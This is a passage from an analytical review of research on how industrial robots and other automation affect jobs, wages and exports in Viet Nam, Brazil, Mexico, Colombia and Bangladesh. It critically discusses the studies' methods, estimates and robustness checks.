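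|---|---|---|---|
| Formal workers with college education | +255,000 | 39,000 to 471,000 | 2.7% |
| Low-skilled formal workers | −66,800 | 15,000 to 119,000 | 2.0% |

These figures compare districts that had above-average exposure with what would have happened there at average exposure, so they are not national totals. They also assume that the effects estimated up to 2020 continued through the pandemic.

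### Foreign factories and foreign customers

One more robot per thousand workers also raised the share of workers in foreign-owned firms by 1.3 percentage points and lowered the share in domestic private firms by the same amount. Domestic private firms, which employed 17.7 per cent of workers in 2020, did not necessarily cut jobs. If their share fell to 16.4 per cent while total employment rose by 6 per cent, they would have employed almost as many workers as before, and foreign-owned firms would have employed about a quarter more.

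The reason domestic firms fell behind is less clear. They may have lost customers to foreign factories with robots (business stealing), or lost skilled workers to employers that paid more. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on which firms automated and who their competitors were.

The Enterprise Survey gives a view of registered firms, although still by district:

| Outcome for registered firms, 2011–2019 | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers |
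|---|---|
| Value added | +2.6 to +2.9% |
| Value added per worker | +1.0 to +1.5% |
| Employment | +0.9 to +1.0% |
| Average wage | no significant change |
| Exports | +7.5 to +8.3% |
| Imports | +10.0 to +13.4% |

Value added grew more than value added per worker, so firms needed more people even though each one produced more. This is consistent with a scale effect larger than the displacement effect. The rise in exports suggests that foreign customers bought much of the extra output. Employment also grew at registered firms in construction and professional services, perhaps because factories and their staff bought more locally. But imports rose even faster than exports, which suggests that many factories assemble foreign parts. Such assembly limits the gain for Vietnamese suppliers.

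The export result is hard to interpret because the survey recorded trade values only in 2011 and 2019, while robots spread mainly from 2016. If a district's exports doubled in 2013 and its factories bought robots in 2017, comparing 2011 with 2019 would still link the exports to the robots. Arias and colleagues' claim that cheaper production won foreign orders is a plausible reading of the figures, but they did not test it directly, as they did not measure prices or the elasticity of demand.

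The employment figure for registered firms is far below the one from the Labour Force Survey. Arias and colleagues explain that the Enterprise Survey leaves out farms, informal businesses and the self-employed, but this probably accounts for only part of the gap. Foreign-owned and domestic private firms together employed about a quarter of workers in 2020, so 1 per cent more jobs in registered firms equals two or three jobs per thousand workers. To reach the main estimate of 62 to 95, each of those jobs would have to come with more than 20 others outside registered firms. The two surveys cover slightly different years, but the smaller estimate is the better guide to what happened in firms.

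If the export explanation is right, the gains also depend on open markets. The World Bank's October 2025 regional update, *Jobs*, reports that East Asian exports face higher trade restrictions. A foreign tariff can cancel the price advantage a robot gives an exporter, but the robot still does the work of the people it replaced.

### Orders diverted from China

Companies were also moving production out of China during the robot surge. Multinationals from richer Asian economies adopted "China Plus One" strategies, adding a second country to their Chinese operations, and trade tensions between China and the United States later sent more orders to Viet Nam. Much of this business was in electronics. In a district with an electronics cluster, the new orders could have increased the number of factories, workers and robots at the same time.

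The foreign instrument does not remove this problem, because electronics makers were adopting robots worldwide while they were leaving China. Electronics and electrical equipment account for 85 per cent of the variation behind the estimates, so the study mostly compares districts that had these two industries in 2011 with districts that did not.

Arias and colleagues tried several ways to deal with it:

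- They controlled for each district's exposure to trade with China. However, they based this on trade between 2000 and 2011, so it cannot directly capture orders that moved after the United States raised tariffs in 2018.
- They controlled for how much foreign companies and special economic zones contributed to each district's economy at the start. The employment gain hardly changed, at 5.7 per cent, or 9.0 per cent without the most exposed districts. Foreign companies that arrived later could still affect the result.
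- They removed one industry at a time. Without electronics the estimate rose to 8.5 per cent, and without cars it was 6.5 per cent, so the result does not depend on car making as it did in Türkiye. But dropping electronics leaves electrical equipment, which the same shift in production could have reached.
- They looked at robots in neighbouring districts, up to 40 kilometres away. Wages and self-employment rose when neighbours had more robots, and there was no sign that neighbours lost jobs. Rivals farther away could still have lost business, and neighbouring districts may simply have shared the same boom.

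The most informative check covers 2011 to 2014, before the surge. In those years, districts that later had more exposure to robots showed no unusual trend in wages or in the proportion of people in work, once the researchers allowed for the districts' initial characteristics. But manufacturing's share of employment and the share of recent migrants were already rising faster in these districts, as one would expect if companies were already building factories there.

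When Arias and colleagues controlled for the earlier trends, the employment gain across all districts fell to about 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. With the most exposed 1 per cent of districts excluded, the gain was about 6 per cent and remained significant. They describe their results as robust to this check, which is fair for the smaller sample but too strong for the full one. The controls also changed which kind of job grew. With the complete set of trend controls, informal wage jobs rose by 6.5 per cent across all districts and formal jobs did not rise.

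The estimated employment gain also depends on the starting year. In comparisons of just two years, starting in 2014 gave a gain of 9 to 10 per cent that was not statistically significant, while starting in 2015 gave a significant gain of less than 4 per cent.

Together, these checks favour an employment gain of roughly 3 to 6 per cent over one of 6 to 9 per cent, and even the lower estimate may include some of the effect of diverted orders. The loss of low-skilled formal jobs is harder to attribute to a boom, since new factories would normally hire such workers.

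### Viet Nam's neighbours and evidence from firms

In *Future Jobs*, Arias and colleagues applied a similar method to Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam together. They estimated that between 2018 and 2022 robots helped create 2 million formal jobs for skilled workers in the five countries and displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers, or 3.3 per cent of that group. That is fewer than one and a half jobs created for each one lost, compared with almost four in the estimates for Viet Nam alone. The two sets of estimates define skilled work slightly differently, but the gap suggests that Viet Nam is an unusually favourable case.

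Wage results were also less favourable in the wider group. People with primary education or less earned lower hourly wages in places with more exposure, whereas in Viet Nam the estimates for this group showed no significant change. According to the report, survey data differ between the five countries, and other national changes could influence the results. For Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, comparisons had to be made between whole provinces, which reduces the number of places compared and hides differences within each province.

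The report's firm-level results are about digital platforms, such as online marketplaces and delivery services. Arias and colleagues measured the spread of platforms through website traffic and internet searches, and followed firms in industries that use platform services. Productivity and value added rose with platform use in both Viet Nam and the Philippines. Average employment per firm rose in Viet Nam but fell in the Philippines, where firms seem to have used platforms to buy services that their own staff once provided.

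These results are correlations, and selling through an online marketplace is different from automating a production line. They show that firms in two neighbouring countries can become more productive with the same technology and then make opposite decisions about hiring. The report found no comparable data on artificial intelligence for firms in the region, so it relied on surveys from the United States, where most firms that had adopted AI reported no significant change in employment.

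## Labour-replacing and labour-assisting machines in Brazil

The studies of Türkiye and Viet Nam measured industrial robots but not the other equipment that factories bought at the same time. Some of that equipment, such as power drills, helps workers do the same task faster. Brazil's customs records cover both kinds of machine. *Robots, Tools, and Jobs* (de Souza and Li, 2023, revised May 2025) used data for 1997 to 2014 and found that machines that replace workers reduced employment where firms imported them, while machines that assist workers raised it by about as much.

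### Sorting 535 machines

Brazilian firms imported 535 types of machinery. In the first version of the paper, de Souza and Li reported that 406 types remained after they removed equipment not used directly in production. They then compared each type's customs description with Wikipedia articles, seven on industrial robots and numerical control and nearly a hundred on tools, from angle grinders to wrenches. A program measured how many words each description shared with each article, giving rare words more weight. A machine counted as a "robot" if the closest article was about robots, and as a "tool" otherwise.

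These "robots" are a much broader group than industrial robots, so "labour-replacing machines" is a clearer name for them. They made up 11 per cent of Brazil's capital imports in 2019, compared with 3 per cent for industrial robots. The closest matches to the robot articles included overhead cranes and computer-controlled lathes and grinders.

The tool group is broader still, because it contains everything else. About nine in ten types counted as tools, so the group must include much of the imported textile machinery, pumps and plastics-processing machines, even though these are not hand-held. In Indonesia, Ing and Zhang counted weaving and knitting machines as automation. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Overhead cranes and thread-rolling machines both need an operator, but the crane was classed as a robot, while the thread-rolling machine was the closest match to the tool articles.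 De Souza and Li defend the crane's classification by pointing out that many industrial robots also lift and move materials.

### When a cheaper machine costs jobs

De Souza and Li begin with a simple model of an economy with two sectors, only one of which can automate. Firms in that sector do each task either with a labour-replacing machine or with workers who use tools, whichever is cheaper. When the price of labour-replacing machines changes, the effect on employment has the same sign as

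(1 − s)(1 − ψ) + θ

Here, s is the automatable sector's share of total output. The elasticity ψ measures how readily buyers switch between the two sectors' products when one becomes cheaper, and θ measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers. Cheaper machines reduce employment if the result is positive and increase it if the result is negative.

The displacement effect is θ. The rest of the formula is the scale effect, which is negative because the model assumes that ψ is greater than one. Two invented cases show how the balance can tip:

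| | Buyers switch a little | Buyers switch a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatable sector's share of output (s) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Switching between sectors (ψ) | 2 | 5 |
| Switching between machines and workers (θ) | 3 | 3 |
| Scale effect, (1 − s)(1 − ψ) | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Sum | +2.2 | −0.2 |
| Effect of cheaper machines on employment | falls | rises |

Firms replace workers equally readily in both cases, but in the second, lower prices attract so many buyers from the other sector that the firms need more workers overall. The result also depends on the size of the automatable sector. If it produced 60 per cent of output instead of 20 per cent, the sum in the second case would be +1.4 and employment would fall, because there would be less spending in the other sector to attract.

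In this model, cheaper tools always raise the employment of low-skilled workers because firms produce more, move some tasks from machines back to workers, and replace some high-skilled staff with low-skilled workers who use tools. This result follows from the assumption that low-skilled workers and tools complement each other, so it needs testing with data.

### A tariff cut that varied by machine

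De Souza and Li's instrument for machine imports was a cut in Brazil's tariffs on capital goods in the early 2000s, from 14 per cent to an average of 8 per cent.

The cut resulted from negotiations in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Its members had agreed to move to a common 14 per cent tariff on capital goods by 2001, but only Brazil did so on time. After Argentina's economic crisis that year, the other members pressed for lower rates to encourage investment. The bloc settled on tariffs of 0 to 13 per cent, with the lowest rates for high-technology machines that no member produced.

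Industries benefited to different degrees from the tariff cuts because they used different machines. Suppose the tariff on computer-controlled lathes falls by 10 percentage points and the tariff on cranes by two. An industry that spent 80 per cent of its budget for labour-replacing machines on lathes and the rest on cranes gets an average cut of 8.4 points (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2). An industry with the opposite mix gets 3.6 points. De Souza and Li fixed these shares at their 1998 values.

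They then multiplied each industry's tariff on labour-replacing machines by a score for how routine its workers' jobs were in each region. For the tariff on tools, they used a score for how much the jobs involved hand tools. The same cut in the machine tariff therefore counts for more in a region where more of the industry's workers do repetitive work.

The cuts were not random, since they depended partly on whether a Mercosur country made the machine. This would distort the results if industries that used foreign high-technology machines were already growing faster or slower than others. De Souza and Li found no significant link between the instruments and earlier changes in employment or wages, from 1993 to 1997. They also found no significant link with subsidised loans, government purchasing or firms' campaign contributions. Brazil had a commodity boom during the study period, but the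 instruments were at most weakly related to export prices. De Souza and Li also controlled for changes in the tariffs on each industry's own products and on its other inputs, which could have affected jobs directly.

### Losses and gains of similar size

The study compares markets, each defined as one industry in one microregion (a group of economically connected municipalities). It covers 538 microregions and 181 industries in agriculture, mining and manufacturing, and measures changes over five years. The employment figures include only formal jobs.

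| Group | 1% more labour-replacing machines | 1% more tools |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.22% | +0.17% |
| No high-school diploma | −0.23% | +0.17% |
| High-school diploma | −0.04% (not significant) | +0.09% |
| At least some college | −0.02% (not significant) | +0.05% (weak evidence) |
| Machine operators and other manual workers | −0.19% | +0.23% |
| Administrative staff | −0.13% | +0.11% |
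| Managers | +0.01% (not significant) | +0.01% (not significant) |

Wages of people without a high-school diploma fell by 0.05 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in imports of labour-replacing machines, and rose by 0.04 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in imports of tools. People with a high-school diploma gained jobs when imports of tools rose, while managers saw no significant effect. De Souza and Li conclude that tools had no significant effect on high-skilled workers, although their later calculations class people with a high-school diploma as high-skilled.

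The directions of the two effects are more certain than their sizes, as the alternative estimates for total employment show:

| Version of the analysis | 1% more labour-replacing machines | 1% more tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.22% | +0.17% |
| No allowance for different growth trends by industry | −0.09% | +0.15% |
| Only machines that closely match an article | −0.16% | +0.23% |
| Machines sorted by a language model | −0.69% | +0.67% |
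| Imports by the US and Europe as instruments | −0.12% | +0.64% |

In the main estimate, the losses from labour-replacing machines and the gains from tools nearly cancel. With US and European imports as instruments, however, the gain from tools is five times the loss. This estimate is the least reliable for tools, because US and European imports only weakly predict Brazil's tool imports.

The percentages also need careful interpretation because many markets imported no labour-replacing machines. To include these markets, de Souza and Li added one dollar to every market's imports before taking logarithms. When a market goes from importing nothing to importing $10,000 of machines, its logarithm therefore rises by 9.2. If they had measured imports in thousands of dollars and added one, it would rise by only 2.4. The estimated effect of "1 per cent more" machines thus depends partly on the unit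 of measurement. This matters because much of the variation came from markets that started or stopped importing. A one-standard-deviation rise in tariff exposure lowered the probability that a market had imported any labour-replacing machine by about 7 percentage points.

### Do tools hide the job losses?

When de Souza and Li left tools out of the analysis, the estimated effect of labour-replacing machines on employment changed from −0.22 per cent to +0.004 per cent, which is not statistically significant. They argue that earlier studies of robots found small effects partly because those studies also left out tools.

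The argument depends on firms buying the two kinds of machine together. A one-standard-deviation fall in exposure to tariffs on labour-replacing machines raised imports of those machines by about 64 per cent and imports of tools by about 74 per cent. The main estimates can be combined to show what this did to jobs:

- 64 per cent more labour-replacing machines reduced employment by about 14.4 per cent (64 × 0.2245).
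- 74 per cent more tools raised it by about 12.9 per cent (74 × 0.1738).
- The net loss was about 1.5 per cent.

A researcher who looks only at labour-replacing machines sees the small net change and may conclude that they displaced hardly anyone.

Whether this is an error depends on why firms bought the tools. De Souza and Li explain that labour-replacing machines make firms more productive, so the firms expand and need more tools. If so, the jobs that come with the tools are part of those machines' scale effect, and the figure of −0.22 per cent would describe an artificial case where firms automate but buy no extra tools. A government that wants to know how cheaper robots affect employment needs the net figure, which is close to zero.

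The omission would distort the estimates if tools became cheaper or better at the same time as robots but for separate reasons. Job gains from the tools would then hide job losses from the robots, and a country that received only the robots would do worse than the estimates suggest.

Oddly, tool imports responded about twice as strongly to tariffs on labour-replacing machines as to tariffs on tools, possibly because firms order whole production lines that contain both types of machine. The text comparison may also have misclassified some labour-replacing machines as tools, in which case the two estimates do not cleanly separate replacement from assistance.

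The evidence that the problem affects other studies is weaker than de Souza and Li suggest. Many of those studies use robot adoption abroad as an instrument, so omitting tools matters only if foreign robot adoption also predicts local purchases of tools. US and European imports of labour-replacing machines did predict Brazil's tool imports in a simple comparison, but the link disappeared once de Souza and Li controlled for earlier employment growth, other tariffs and the year.

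### Inside the firms that imported machines

These market-level estimates include jobs lost at local competitors. In the 2023 version of the paper, de Souza and Li also followed individual firms. Firms that imported labour-replacing machines had no significant change in employment compared with similar firms, while those that imported tools grew.

If both sets of results are right, many of the jobs lost to labour-replacing machines were at firms that did not import them. Business stealing would produce this pattern, as would the tendency of growing firms to automate.

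The firm-level sample is unusual, though. The customs data did not name importers, so de Souza and Li could identify a firm only if it was the sole importer in its industry and city that year. They identified the firm in about 0.3 per cent of transactions, covering 9,939 establishments. They describe the results as correlations, partly because firms may adjust their workforce before a machine arrives.

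### From local markets to the whole country

To estimate the national effects, de Souza and Li built a larger model in which workers can change industry, region and level of education, or leave the labour force. They chose its main parameters so that simulated tariff cuts reproduced their estimates. They then calculated the effects of the fall in import prices between 1997 and 2014, which was 49 per cent for labour-replacing machines and 42 per cent for tools.

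| Which machines became cheaper | Employment | GDP | Workers' welfare | Pay gap between high- and low-skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.3% | +6.1% | +3.2% | −8.5% |
| Only tools | +0.1% | +3.9% | +3.7% | −12.2% |
| Only labour-replacing machines | −0.5% | +2.0% | −0.5% | +3.8% |

Total employment hardly changes in any of the three cases. Even when only labour-replacing machines become cheaper, it falls by just half a per cent, because most displaced workers in the model find other jobs. Pay changes more, because cheaper tools raise demand for low-skilled workers while cheaper labour-replacing machines reduce it. In the model, workers' welfare is highest with a tariff of about 14 per cent on labour-replacing machines and a subsidy of about 1 per cent on tools. Before the reform, Brazil charged a 14 per cent tariff on both.

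In this model θ is 14.9, so firms switch between machines and workers very readily. At that value, under the simple formula, cheaper labour-replacing machines could add jobs only if ψ were above about 16, even with a tiny automatable sector. But de Souza and Li chose θ to match the job losses they had already estimated, so its high value is not separate evidence of displacement.

The model has no informal sector, although more than 40 per cent of Brazilian workers were informal in much of this period, so a machine operator who loses a formal job and starts selling food in the street would count as having left work. To check whether informal employment changed, de Souza and Li looked at fines for hiring unregistered workers and found that neither kind of machine had a significant effect on them. The check is weak because its margins of error are wide and it cannot detect people who began working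 for themselves.

### Five years before productivity rises

Rodrigo (2021), in *Robot Adoption, Organizational Capital, and the Productivity Paradox*, studied only industrial robots. Brazil made none, so customs records should capture every new one. Using event studies covering 2000 to 2013, Rodrigo compared Brazilian microregions that imported more robots with those that imported fewer. By 2014, 268 microregions had imported robots and 290 never had.

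Output per formal worker did not rise significantly until five years after the robots arrived, and the effect was largest after six. Over ten years, an extra $3 of robots per worker was associated with a 2.7 per cent gain in productivity and a 1.2 per cent gain in average wages. The estimates imply that employment fell by about 0.3 per cent, with a margin of error from a 0.8 per cent loss to a 0.2 per cent gain.

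Rodrigo attributes the delay to reorganisation. A firm that adopts a robot has to work out which tasks its workers should now do, and they need time to become good at them. Worker records support this. Normally about 12 per cent of workers changed occupation within their firm each year. In places that adopted robots, the share rose by about three percentage points and stayed higher for five years, with many people moving from production to support work. Workers' average time in their current occupation at the firm fell immediately and took about six years to recover. The 2023 version of Rodrigo's paper also puts the delay at five years.

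Research cited by Rodrigo found that productivity in Denmark peaked only three years after adoption. High firing costs may make the process slower in Brazil, because firms retrain existing staff instead of replacing them. Within Brazil, productivity rose earlier where dismissing workers was cheaper.

The productivity gain is too large to come from the robots alone. For a worker who produces $10,000 of output a year, a 2.7 per cent gain is worth $270 a year, compared with $3 of robots per worker. Car makers bought more than two-thirds of Brazil's robots, and Rodrigo found that robot imports jumped when car plants opened or expanded. A new plant also brings buildings, other machines and suppliers, which could explain the size of the gain. It may take years to reach full production, which could explain some of the delay. Rodrigo obtained similar results using US robot adoption as an instrument,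 but better conditions for car making in both countries could also affect those results.

Workers in places that adopted robots were no more likely to leave their employers, but firms there became less likely to hire. People looking for work may therefore have had more difficulty finding jobs, even though total employment did not change significantly.

De Souza and Li measured employment over the same five years in which firms imported the machines, so if productivity and sales gains come later, their estimates include most of the displacement effect but only part of the scale effect. Rodrigo's ten-year results allow more time for sales to grow, but they do not separate the effect of robots from that of the tools that firms bought with them. Both studies end before the recent advances in AI, which de Souza has since examined in work presented at the Chicago Fed.

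## Domestic and foreign robots in Mexico and Colombia

Robots installed in the United States can change employment at a Mexican car-parts factory. About 80 per cent of Mexico's exports go to the United States, and a US customer that automates may order more or fewer Mexican parts. In Brazil, researchers studied only the machines that local firms imported, but Mexico experienced automation both at home and in the United States. Mexican factories had more than 45,000 robots by 2020, after growth of about 40 per cent a year since 2011. US factories added 234,000 robots between 1993 and 2015.

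### Robots in Mexican factories

Serrano (2024), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, used customs records to find when each of Mexico's commuting zones (groups of municipalities linked by daily travel to work) first imported robots. Mexico makes hardly any robots, so the records should cover nearly all of those in use there. Serrano excluded zones that already imported robots in 2006 and compared 71 zones that started later with zones that had not yet started. Zones that import robots are larger and more industrial, but among the importers, earlier employment and wages did not predict which zones started first.

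Over the first four years, formal employment was on average 1.6 per cent higher than in the comparison zones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 0.7 per cent. Average formal wages did not fall. After five to eight years the gain in employment reached 6.9 per cent, but few zones had imported robots for that long, so this figure may describe only the earliest adopters. Census data on firms up to 2018 show that value added per worker, payrolls and investment all rose in the industries most likely to automate, such as machinery, plastics and vehicles.

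These results do not rule out that the robots displaced some workers. The main analysis treats a zone's first import the same way whether local firms bought two robots or 200. In a zone with 50,000 formal workers, a loss of 0.7 per cent is 350 jobs, so the analysis would not detect two robots that replaced 15 people each. When Serrano counted a zone as an adopter only once its imports were large relative to factory wages, the estimates stayed positive. The result also hardly changed after allowing for openings of large plants, such as new car plants, which could explain both the robots and the jobs.

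Serrano explains the absence of losses with a task-based model. When robots take over a small additional share of tasks, the proportional change in the demand for labour, per unit of that share, is

−1 ÷ (1 − I) + σ × (w − r) ÷ (I × r + (1 − I) × w)

Here, I is the share of tasks that robots already do, w is the cost of a worker, r is the cost of a robot doing the same work, and σ is the elasticity of demand. The first term is the displacement effect and the second is the scale effect. Suppose a robot costs 30 per cent less than a worker. Automation then adds jobs in a factory without robots if σ is above 3.3, but where robots already do half the tasks, σ has to be above 5.7.

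Serrano argues that Mexico has an advantage over the United States on both counts, because it is at an earlier stage of automation and its exporters sell to price-sensitive foreign buyers. Arias and colleagues make a similar argument about exporters in Viet Nam. Serrano did not measure the elasticity of demand, so the explanation is untested.

### Higher unemployment in exposed districts

Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023) found less favourable effects for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico together in *The impact of robots in Latin America*. The average yearly rise in exposure to robots, 0.027 per thousand workers, increased unemployment by 0.10 percentage points and the share of employees in informal work, defined as work without pension contributions, by 0.23 points. Young people and those with only a secondary education were the most likely to end up in informal work, while people over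 50 saw little change in unemployment or informality.

Labour markets improved in most districts during the period, so the estimates mean that exposed districts improved less.

| | Serrano | Brambilla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Mexico | Argentina, Brazil and Mexico |
| Period | First robot imports after 2006, jobs up to 2019 | 2004–2016 |
| Places compared | 71 commuting zones | 91 cities and states |
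| Measure of robots | Actual imports | Exposure based on industry counts |
| Basis of comparison | Year in which imports began | Industry mix in the early 1990s, with robots in 22 European countries as the instrument |
| Jobs data | Social security records of formal jobs | Household surveys that include informal work |

How informal work is treated explains part of the difference. If more people look for work and the number of formal jobs stays the same, unemployment and informality can rise without changing Serrano's main figures. Serrano checked informal work in a separate survey that represents only some large cities. The number of informal workers there fell at first and rose later.

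The two studies' findings on formal jobs, however, conflict. Brambilla and colleagues estimated that the average yearly rise in exposure reduced formal jobs by about 0.7 per cent. This result is less robust than their findings on unemployment and informality, because it lost statistical significance when they allowed for shocks shared by districts with similar industries.

The choice of instrument does not seem to explain the conflict. Serrano applied a similar method to Mexican commuting zones, using European robots as the instrument, and found no clear loss of jobs or wages from 2011 to 2015, although the estimates were imprecise. The losses that Brambilla and colleagues found may therefore have come mainly from Argentina or Brazil, but they had too few districts to estimate each country separately.

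Brambilla and colleagues' estimates also look too large. They imply that one more robot per thousand workers would raise unemployment by 3.8 percentage points, or roughly 40 people per robot. The researchers urge caution and suggest that their measure of robot exposure may also reflect software and other automation. The car industry carries 86.5 per cent of the weight in their instrument, so other changes in car making could affect the result, though it hardly changed when they dropped the six districts most dependent on cars.

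### US robots and Mexican exports

Reshoring means bringing production back from abroad. A US company that assembles radios in Mexico because labour is cheap may find that robots can do the work for less at home. According to *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020), the company might not put the robots in Mexico instead because fitting a robot into a production line adds 40 to 150 per cent to its price, and the necessary specialists are easier to find in the United States. Faber's estimates also include production that would have moved to Mexico but never did.

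To measure exposure to US robots, Faber used employment in maquiladoras, factories that import parts duty-free, assemble them and export the product:

exposure of zone c = Σ over industries i of [share of c's workers in industry i's maquiladoras in 1990] × [US robots added in industry i × Mexican imports as a share of US output in industry i in 1992] ÷ [thousands of maquiladora workers in industry i in Mexico in 1990]

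Suppose US electronics makers add 20,000 robots, and imports from Mexico equal 5 per cent of US electronics output. The formula treats 1,000 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. It assigns 100 of them to a zone with a tenth of Mexico's electronics maquiladora jobs. If 50,000 people work in that zone, its exposure is two robots per thousand workers. Only 251 of Mexico's 1,805 commuting zones had any exposure, because most had no maquiladora workers in 1990.

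Faber used robot growth in nine European countries as an instrument for US robot growth, and used how much each US industry bought from abroad overall as an instrument for reliance on Mexican imports.

One more competing robot per thousand workers lowered the share of working-age people in private paid employment by 0.58 percentage points per decade. For a zone with average exposure, the loss between 1990 and 2015 was 0.43 points. This amounts to about 270,000 jobs across Mexico, or slightly more than one for each robot added in the United States. The national figure is valid only if US robots had little effect on Mexican zones in other ways, such as through cheaper goods. The employment measure excludes the self-employed, so some of the people who lost these jobs may still have had work.

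All of the loss came after 2000. Machine operators accounted for nearly all of it, and men and people with only primary education lost the most. Craft employment rose slightly, perhaps because some displaced operators took craft jobs.

Between 2004 and 2014, US robots also reduced the gain in exports per worker by about $1,600 in a zone with average exposure, compared with an average gain of $8,200. The number of exporting plants per worker fell in exposed zones relative to other zones. The evidence on export values is less robust than the evidence on jobs, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when Faber compared only zones that had maquiladoras in 1990, although the fall in exporting plants remained significant.

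Competition from China could also explain the losses, because it grew in the same years and affected many of the same factories. Faber controlled for Chinese imports into Mexico and the United States, tariff changes under the 1994 North American trade agreement and the spread of computers. These controls reduced the estimated effect from 0.75 to 0.58 percentage points. The effect remained significant whichever industry Faber removed, and exposed zones had no unusual employment trend between 1970 and 1990 once Faber allowed for their initial characteristics. US robots therefore probably reduced employment in Mexico, although the size of the reduction depends on how well the controls capture Chinese competition.

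Faber found no robust effect of Mexico's own robots once the analysis included US robots. US robots may also explain some of the losses that Brambilla and colleagues attribute to local robots, because their instrument, robot growth in European industries, also predicts robot growth in the same industries in the US. They controlled for each district's exposure to offshoring, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

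### Colombia, a country with 124 robots

Colombia allows a cleaner test of foreign automation, because it had only 19 robots in 2011 and 124 in 2016. The United States bought about a third of its exports. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* by Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020) uses social security records to estimate that each additional US robot removed about one formal job in Colombia, for a total of 63,000 to 100,000 jobs between 2011 and 2016. It cites Group Phoenix, a packaging company that moved 145 jobs from Colombia to Virginia in 2016. The packaging industry uses many robots, but Virginia's governor credited the state's advanced-manufacturing hub for the move.

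The latest version, *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* by Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), follows 2.9 million formal workers from 2009 to 2016. Those in industries highly exposed to US robots earned less over the period but did not spend fewer years in formal work. Earnings losses were larger for older workers and high earners, and about twice as large at companies with more than 250 employees.

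The slides' own figures suggest a loss of 1.4 per cent of one year's earnings, spread over the whole period, not 1.4 per cent of cumulative earnings as the slides state. The coefficient is a loss of 1.9 per cent of a year's earnings for each additional robot per thousand US workers. A loss of 1.4 per cent of cumulative earnings would require a gap of about seven robots per thousand workers between high- and low-exposure industries. Such a gap is very unlikely because average exposure was only 0.57.

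Workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, while those who changed industry or moved to another area lost the most, perhaps because their skills were worth less elsewhere. But workers choose whether to move, and those who found a good job in their own industry may have had better prospects anyway.

The findings on jobs differ between the two versions of the research. In 2020, Kugler and colleagues reported more dismissals and the greatest harm to women, older workers and people in small and medium-sized firms. In 2025, Kugler and colleagues found that exposed workers left their employers less often. Firms could still have cut jobs by hiring fewer new workers, whom the later study does not track. But the later study no longer shows a rise in dismissals, so the estimate of up to 100,000 lost jobs now looks doubtful.

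The export results also fit reshoring only partly. Colombian exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector (farming and mining), even though most US robots are in factories. A drop in US demand for oil or other raw materials could produce the same result. Outside the primary sector, exports of finished goods fell a little, while exports of parts and materials did not change significantly. Earnings losses were also clearer in industries that exported finished goods. These results fit reshoring better, because US factories that use robots to assemble finished products replace imports of those products but still need parts.

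### When foreign robots bring more orders

Suppose a US factory makes 100,000 pumps a year and buys one part for each from a supplier in Mexico. Robots then lower the factory's costs, and it sells 20 per cent more pumps. If it keeps buying every part from Mexico, the supplier's orders rise to 120,000. If robots also let the factory make some of the parts itself, the supplier still sells more parts than before as long as the factory makes less than a sixth of them.

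Several studies found that the extra orders outweighed reshoring. Faber summarises work by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, who found that robots in rich countries on average raised imports from developing countries. The robots raised rich countries' exports even more, so some factories in poorer countries may have gained foreign orders while others lost customers at home. For the United States alone, the researchers found no rise in imports from developing countries.

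Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They used the text of robot patents to identify when particular tasks became possible to automate. This gave them variation in robot use that did not come from a firm's own growth. Using robots led firms to import more from lower-income countries. In the 2020 version, they also reported that these firms had more affiliates there.

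The Spanish and Mexican results can both be right. A Spanish firm that never moved work abroad has no work to bring back, whereas many US companies already used Mexican workers for assembly that robots could do. The Spanish study also uses data on individual firms. If adopters took sales from Spanish competitors, those competitors may have bought less from abroad, and total Spanish imports from poorer countries would have risen by less than the firm-level results suggest.

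Even within Mexico, the effect seems to depend on the type of work. *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) covers Mexican exports from 2004 to 2014. According to the summary by Kugler and colleagues, one more robot per thousand US workers lowered growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. But Artuc and colleagues found no effect on total wage employment. Manufacturing jobs fell in areas where occupations were easy to automate and rose in other areas. Unlike Faber, they also found that local automation harmed local workers.

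Lin and Li's results for China fit this too, since parts suppliers gained from European robots and finished-goods suppliers lost. Exporters are therefore most likely to lose orders when they assemble finished products by hand for a customer who can automate that assembly at home. They are more likely to gain when they make a part that robots cannot yet produce cheaply and their customer's sales are growing. No study has tested both conditions together.

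### Exporters that do not automate

An exporting plant that buys no robots can still lose jobs if its customers automate the work it does.

The hypothetical factory described earlier employed 100 people and could make the same output with 75 after automating. If it does not automate and loses 10 per cent of its orders to US producers that use robots, it needs 90 workers, more than it would have kept by automating. If it loses 40 per cent, it needs 60, so automating would save 15 jobs, provided that the factory kept all its orders.

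It is not known whether automating keeps those orders. Serrano did not test whether Mexican zones with robots lost fewer exports to US automation, and Faber measured places rather than individual plants, so neither study shows how plants that adopted robots fared against other exporters. Researchers could find out by linking Mexico's robot imports to each plant's sales to the United States. Waiting is less risky for a plant whose work is hard to automate, and its customers' robots may even bring it more orders.

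## Automated machines in Bangladesh's garment factories

Clothing brought in 85 per cent of Bangladesh's export income in the year to June 2023, and only China exports more clothing. The World Bank (2021) reports that the industry provides about four million jobs, but says that automation has slowed job creation in recent years. The new machines are mostly automatic knitters, cutters and improved sewing machines, so a study that counted only industrial robots would miss nearly all of this automation.

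### Why sewing is hard to automate

Sewing is hard for robots because cloth folds, stretches and slips, whereas a car door keeps its shape and can be gripped in the same place every time. Someone at a sewing machine feels two layers moving under the needle and keeps their edges together by pulling one or easing the other. A robot would have to detect and correct the same small movements at full sewing speed, then adjust to a different fabric for the next order. Low wages also mean that automating this work would save less money. Viet Nam's textile industry, too, had hardly any robots during the country's robot boom.

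Garment makers have instead automated steps in which the cloth lies flat or has yet to be made, along with some single sewing operations:

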